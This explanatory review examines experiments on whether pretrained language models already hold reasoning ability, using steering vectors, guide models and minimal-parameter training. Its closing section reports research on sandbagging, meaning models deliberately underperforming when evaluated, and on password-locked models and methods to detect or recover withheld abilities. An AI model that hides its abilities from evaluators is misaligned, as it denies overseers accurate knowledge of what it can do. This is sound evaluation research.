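Here $A$ is accuracy, and the target is the stronger version. Suppose a pretrained model solves 40% of a set of problems and a version with extra reasoning training solves 80%. If steering raises the pretrained model to 70%, the recovery is 75%. This figure depends heavily on the baseline. If a better prompt alone would have raised the pretrained model to 60%, steering closes only half of the remaining gap.

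The stronger version proves that the ability exists after training, but not that the pretrained model already had it. Models that researchers deliberately trained to withhold an ability provide a more reliable test, because the ability is certainly there. Most experiments, however, are about mathematical reasoning.

### A pretrained model with a reasoning model as its guide

Models with reasoning training write long solutions in which they plan, check their work and sometimes abandon an approach. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues ask whether a pretrained model can already take these steps and merely fails to take them at the right time. The paper came out in October 2025, and a heavily revised version appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

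They combine two models. The pretrained model writes the solution, while a reasoning-trained model follows along and decides when to add one of 5 to 15 steering vectors. In the 2026 version, they make the vectors in three steps:

1. A small sparse autoencoder sorts the reasoning model's sentences into categories, such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations".
2. The pretrained model reads solutions by the reasoning model. Venhoff and colleagues mark the points where its most probable next token differs from the one the reasoning model wrote.
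3. They train one vector per category to make the reasoning model's token more likely at those points. A small network, trained at the same time, sets how strongly to add the vector.

They kept the MATH-500 test problems out of the training questions. They also trained three sets of vectors for each pair of models and chose the best set on separate questions, so tuning on the test doesn't explain the results.

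The hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it had been trained on demonstrations, which were solutions written by the much stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The demonstration-trained pairs recovered less even though the guide steered more of their tokens. On MATH-500, it steered 12% to 23% of tokens in those four pairs and 5% to 12% in the four pairs trained by reinforcement learning.

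One possible reason is that demonstrations teach a model something new. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts, whereas a stronger model's solutions can contain steps the pretrained model would almost never produce. In support of this, Yue and colleagues found through repeated sampling that training on such solutions increased the number of problems a model could solve at all.

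Another possible reason is that training on demonstrations changes too much for a few vectors to copy. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared next-token probabilities before and after training. Reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe and more than 98% with another. Training on demonstrations changed them at many more positions. Some of those changes may affect only style, so the 11% figure doesn't prove that the rest of the gap is new ability.

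### What the controls and the prompt reveal

The October 2025 version includes controls for its best result, in which the reasoning model QwQ-32B guided the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B on MATH-500. That version also used a general vector, trained on random samples of QwQ's solutions to capture their shared features, such as writing in the first person. The controls kept this vector and changed the rest.

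| Version | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, unsteered | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and category vectors, category picked at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

The general vector alone accounted for 13.4 of the 21 points gained, so nearly two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on the categories. The remaining 7.6 points depended on applying the right vectors at the right moments. Random vectors, or real ones in random order, added a point or less, which could easily be due to chance on 500 problems.

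However, QwQ influenced which words appeared as well as when steering was applied. At each steered token, the October method tried several steering strengths and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. Results improved when there were more options to choose from. Guided by its own reasoning-trained counterpart, Qwen2.5-14B scored 69.4% on MATH-500 with six strengths and 74.6% with up to 50 combinations of strength and stretch of text.

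In the 2026 version, the small network sets the strength based on the pretrained model's activations, which gives the reasoning model less influence. This may partly explain why recovery fell for the demonstration-trained pairs. In the October version, recovery on MATH-500 averaged 34% across the same four pairs and was 58% and 57% for the two largest. The 2026 version also reclassifies QwQ as trained with both demonstrations and reinforcement learning, so its well-known 91% recovery can't be attributed to either kind of training alone.

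The prompt changed too, and this weakened the baseline. In October, the pretrained and hybrid models both received a request to reason step by step, and the unsteered Qwen2.5-32B solved 92.6% of GSM8K's word problems. In 2026, they received only the question and a space for the answer, and the unsteered score was about 69.5%. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. But if QwQ's October score of 96.4% still applied, the old prompt alone would close 86% of the new gap:

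$$\frac{92.6-69.5}{96.4-69.5}=0.86.$$

Other settings may have changed between the versions, so this is only a rough estimate. It suggests that on easy problems, prompting the model to reason can recover much of what the vectors recover. On harder problems, prompting accounts for less of the gain. On MATH-500, the October hybrids gained 15 to 21 points over step-by-step prompting with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, but only about 2 points with the two smaller ones.

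### Training nothing but the vectors

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler experiment without a guide. It added one vector after every layer and trained only those vectors by reinforcement learning. After training, the vectors are the same for every problem and token. The table compares this method with reinforcement learning on all of a model's weights, when training and test problems come from the same dataset. The scores are averages over eight sampled answers per problem.

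| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | Vectors only | All weights | MATH, unsteered | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% |

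The scores near zero are misleading because the marking program accepted only answers inside a special box command, which a pretrained model is unlikely to write. With a step-by-step prompt, Llama-3.1-8B solved 37.8% of GSM8K problems in Venhoff and colleagues' tests. Measured from that score, the vectors' gain on GSM8K shrinks from 69 points to about 33. Recovery falls much less, from 92% to about 84%, because the fully trained model's gain shrinks as well.

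Sinii and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models already had the reasoning skills. This conclusion rests on their explicit assumption that a vector can amplify only features the model already contains, which is close to what the experiment was meant to find out. Training can push activations to values that no ordinary text would produce, and later layers might turn those values into something new. The conclusion therefore needs an independent limit on what training can put into the vectors.

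In a follow-up, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, examined what such vectors do. They averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks and reported the unsteered models under both sampling and greedy decoding:

| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, sampling at temperature 1 | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Unsteered, greedy decoding | 24.8% | 21.5% |
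| Vectors at every layer, sampling | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights trained, sampling | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The vectors improved Llama's score by 14.1 points over sampling, but by only 4.3 over greedy decoding. Training works partly by stopping the model from choosing improbable tokens, which greedy decoding does without any training. On Qwen, the vectors still beat greedy decoding by 18 points.

Much of that lead may come from a single word. Steering at the last layer amounts to adding a fixed bias to the logits, and on Qwen the vector trained for that layer mainly made answers more likely to begin with "To", as in "To solve this problem". Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt, which raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points under both sampling and greedy decoding. With greedy decoding and the extra word, the unsteered model therefore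 scored about 35%, nearly three quarters of the way from its sampled score to the steered model's score.

The effect was weaker on Llama, where the word was "Step". In both models, vectors at earlier layers affected more than the opening word. A single vector at a middle layer of Qwen raised accuracy to 40.1%, compared with 29.4% for one after the last layer.

The vectors also partly transferred between related models. Vectors trained on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B gave its instruction-trained version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the figure was 55%. This suggests that the vectors act on something already present before instruction training. But vectors from Qwen's mathematics version made its instruction-trained version worse.

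### An opening word and later choices

The start of an answer also matters a great deal when it comes from a reasoning-trained model. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) gave the pretrained model the first 20 tokens of solutions from a model changed by reinforcement learning. When the pretrained model continued from there, it came close to the accuracy of the fully trained model.

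Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, separated the opening from the choices that follow. They used 120 AIME competition problems, the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. They compared the two models' most probable tokens at each position and inserted the trained model's token where the two differed. Elsewhere, the pretrained model sampled its own token at temperature 0.6.

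| Method | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, sampling | 10.0% | 0% |
| Pretrained model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with its own top token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's top token wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, including "Alright" at the start of every answer. The recovery of 90.5% has a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. The smaller gains are less certain, because the pretrained model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% in repeated runs. The choice of baseline also matters, because a single run of greedy decoding solved 15% of the 60 most recent problems, compared with about 11% for sampling.

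These results complicate the idea that reasoning training teaches a model only when to use its skills. Using the pretrained model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement raised accuracy by 1.5 points over the opening word alone, and using the trained model's tokens instead added another 3.7 points. Choosing the right token therefore helped more than knowing where to intervene. Fixed rules did worse still, and one that inserted "Wait" at certain points, in imitation of the trained model, cut accuracy to 4.5%.

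A model trained to reason rarely chooses tokens that the pretrained model gave a low probability. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that almost all the tokens that reinforcement learning promotes were already among the pretrained model's five most probable, with an average rank of about two. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) found that a small Qwen3 model differed markedly from a reasoning model on about 8% of tokens. These tokens tended to concern planning and to come early, at points where the pretrained model was uncertain.

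A model can assign each of these choices a substantial probability and still almost never make all of them, because small chances of error add up over a long solution. In the reverse experiment in *Sparse but Critical*, inserting a similarly small number of the pretrained model's tokens into the trained model's solutions was enough to bring accuracy down to the pretrained level.

Repeated sampling gives an idea of how much the pretrained model could do unaided. With 256 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the pretrained model could be due to chance. The borrowed tokens therefore made success far more frequent, but there is no firm evidence that they made more problems solvable.

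### A direction that does nothing in the pretrained model

Reasoning models typically backtrack, which means they drop one line of reasoning and try another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this habit in Llama-3.1-8B and a version of that model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

Ward and colleagues ran the same solutions through the pretrained model and the reasoning model. For each model, they made a vector by subtracting its overall average activation from its average activation about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Adding either vector made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often but did not have this effect on the pretrained model.

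The pretrained model therefore represents something related to backtracking but doesn't act on it. For example, it may detect when a writer is about to have second thoughts, which would help it predict the next word. Later training appears to have connected that signal to the model's own behaviour. On this account, the pretrained model had only part of what it needed to backtrack.

This finding seems to conflict with Venhoff and colleagues' claim that vectors can make pretrained models perform each kind of reasoning step. However, Ward and colleagues made their vectors by subtracting averages, while Venhoff and colleagues trained theirs to produce the reasoning model's words, and that training may have supplied the missing connection. The same pair of models also did poorly as a hybrid on hard problems, recovering 56% of the gap on GSM8K but only 3.5% on MATH-500 in the October results.

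Ward and colleagues tested only one pair of models and counted words instead of measuring accuracy. A pretrained model might reconsider a step without writing "wait", and some other vector might have worked. Their result still shows that finding a direction in a model's activations does not prove that the model can use it.

### How much information comes from outside

All the successful recoveries of reasoning used information that the unsteered model didn't have. Some of this information is in vectors that stay the same for every problem, and the rest is supplied while the model is solving a particular problem. These two sources provide very different amounts of information.

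Fixed vectors can hold a lot of information. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each layer's activation vector has 4,096 numbers. One trained vector per layer therefore adds up to about 131,000 numbers, or 260 kilobytes at the usual precision, which is as much as the plain text of a short book. These vectors can't contain the answers to unseen problems, but they have room for general methods of solving them.

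The training sets a tighter limit. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong marks, each attempt brings in at most one bit of information about the answers, and everything else in the attempt comes from the model. A run on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, therefore yields at most 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to set just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total. These numbers control the size of randomly chosen changes to the model's weights, so the method isn't steering, but it measures how much information a gain requires. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of that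 gain.

Twenty-six bytes can hold only 26 letters of text. That is too little to contain a method for solving competition problems, so the method must already have been in the model. This is the strongest evidence for latent ability among these experiments, but the model had already received instruction training, and the scores for the untrained and fully trained versions came from another paper. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no instruction training, needed more than 26 bytes. With 392 numbers, it made about 70% of the full gain.

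The paper's best-known result, 91% on GSM8K, may be a smaller improvement than the text suggests. The text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but a table gives it as 88.2% and attributes the 76% to a smaller model. The gain is therefore either 15 points or less than 4.

Training on demonstrations worked much less well with so few numbers, reaching 83% compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from demonstrations cannot tell which features of a solution matter, so it must learn the wording as well as the method. Marking answers right or wrong singles out only the features that affect success. This could also explain why Venhoff and colleagues' few vectors recovered so little from demonstration-trained models.

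A guide that intervenes during each problem is a much wider channel. Suppose the pretrained model writes a 500-token solution, and the guide steers 12% of the tokens, choosing each time among ten vectors. The choice of positions can carry up to $500\,H(0.12)$ bits, where $H(0.12)\approx0.53$ is the information in one yes-or-no choice with a 12% chance of "yes". The choice of vectors adds $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits for each of the 60 steered tokens. The total is

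$$500\times0.53+60\times3.3\approx460\text{ bits}.$$

The guide receives the problem and the solution so far, so it may detect an error that the pretrained model has missed. Steering the model towards checking at that point would then pass on information about the error. The pattern of steering could in principle encode the answer itself many times over, since an AIME answer is below 1,000 and takes only ten bits. But nothing suggests that the guide transmits answers this way, and the vectors are probably too crude for it.

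In their October version, Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors contain too little information to produce the right words across hundreds of problems. That is true, but they don't account for the guide's choices, which differ for every problem. A stricter test would use the pretrained model's own activations to decide when to steer. This looks feasible, because Zhang and colleagues found that the pretrained model's confidence helps to identify the positions where reinforcement learning makes the largest changes. Until someone runs that test, vectors trained by reinforcement learning and used without a guide are better evidence of latent ability than the hybrid.

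### Models trained to withhold an ability

Nobody knows in advance how well a pretrained model could reason. Researchers have therefore trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, so that they can measure the ability directly. They then try to match that score without using the password. These models stand in for one that sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms when people test it.

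In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tried to restore the hidden abilities by further training. A few high-quality demonstrations often restored full performance. Training on one hidden ability could also restore others, including some behind a different password. The demonstrations could hardly have taught the model those other abilities, so they must have stopped it from hiding them.

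Reinforcement learning, which used only scores for the model's own attempts, often worked too. But Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations. Evaluators would face this problem if a model's hidden ability exceeded any person's.

Adding random noise to a model's weights can recover a withheld ability without any demonstrations. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. Ordinary models got steadily worse as the noise increased, but models that were holding back sometimes improved, probably because the noise disrupted the withholding before it seriously damaged the ability. In one test, noise restored full performance in Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters.

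This method adds noise to the weights, so it isn't steering, but it almost entirely avoids the problem of outside information, because noise contains nothing about mathematics or any other subject. If the noise reliably raises a score, the ability was already in the model. The evaluator has to average over many random draws, because picking the best one after seeing the scores would introduce outside information.

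Activation steering has a weaker record. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij et al., 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and further training on models with hidden abilities. On multiple-choice questions, prompting restored the hidden performance but steering did not. On a programming task, only further training worked on the most resistant models. The steered models still had the ability, so a low score under steering is poor evidence that an ability is missing.

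Further training has the opposite weakness. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had one team prepare a set of models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the full performance of the models that were holding back, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a higher score after such training alone whether the model had been withholding the ability or had never shown it under ordinary prompting.
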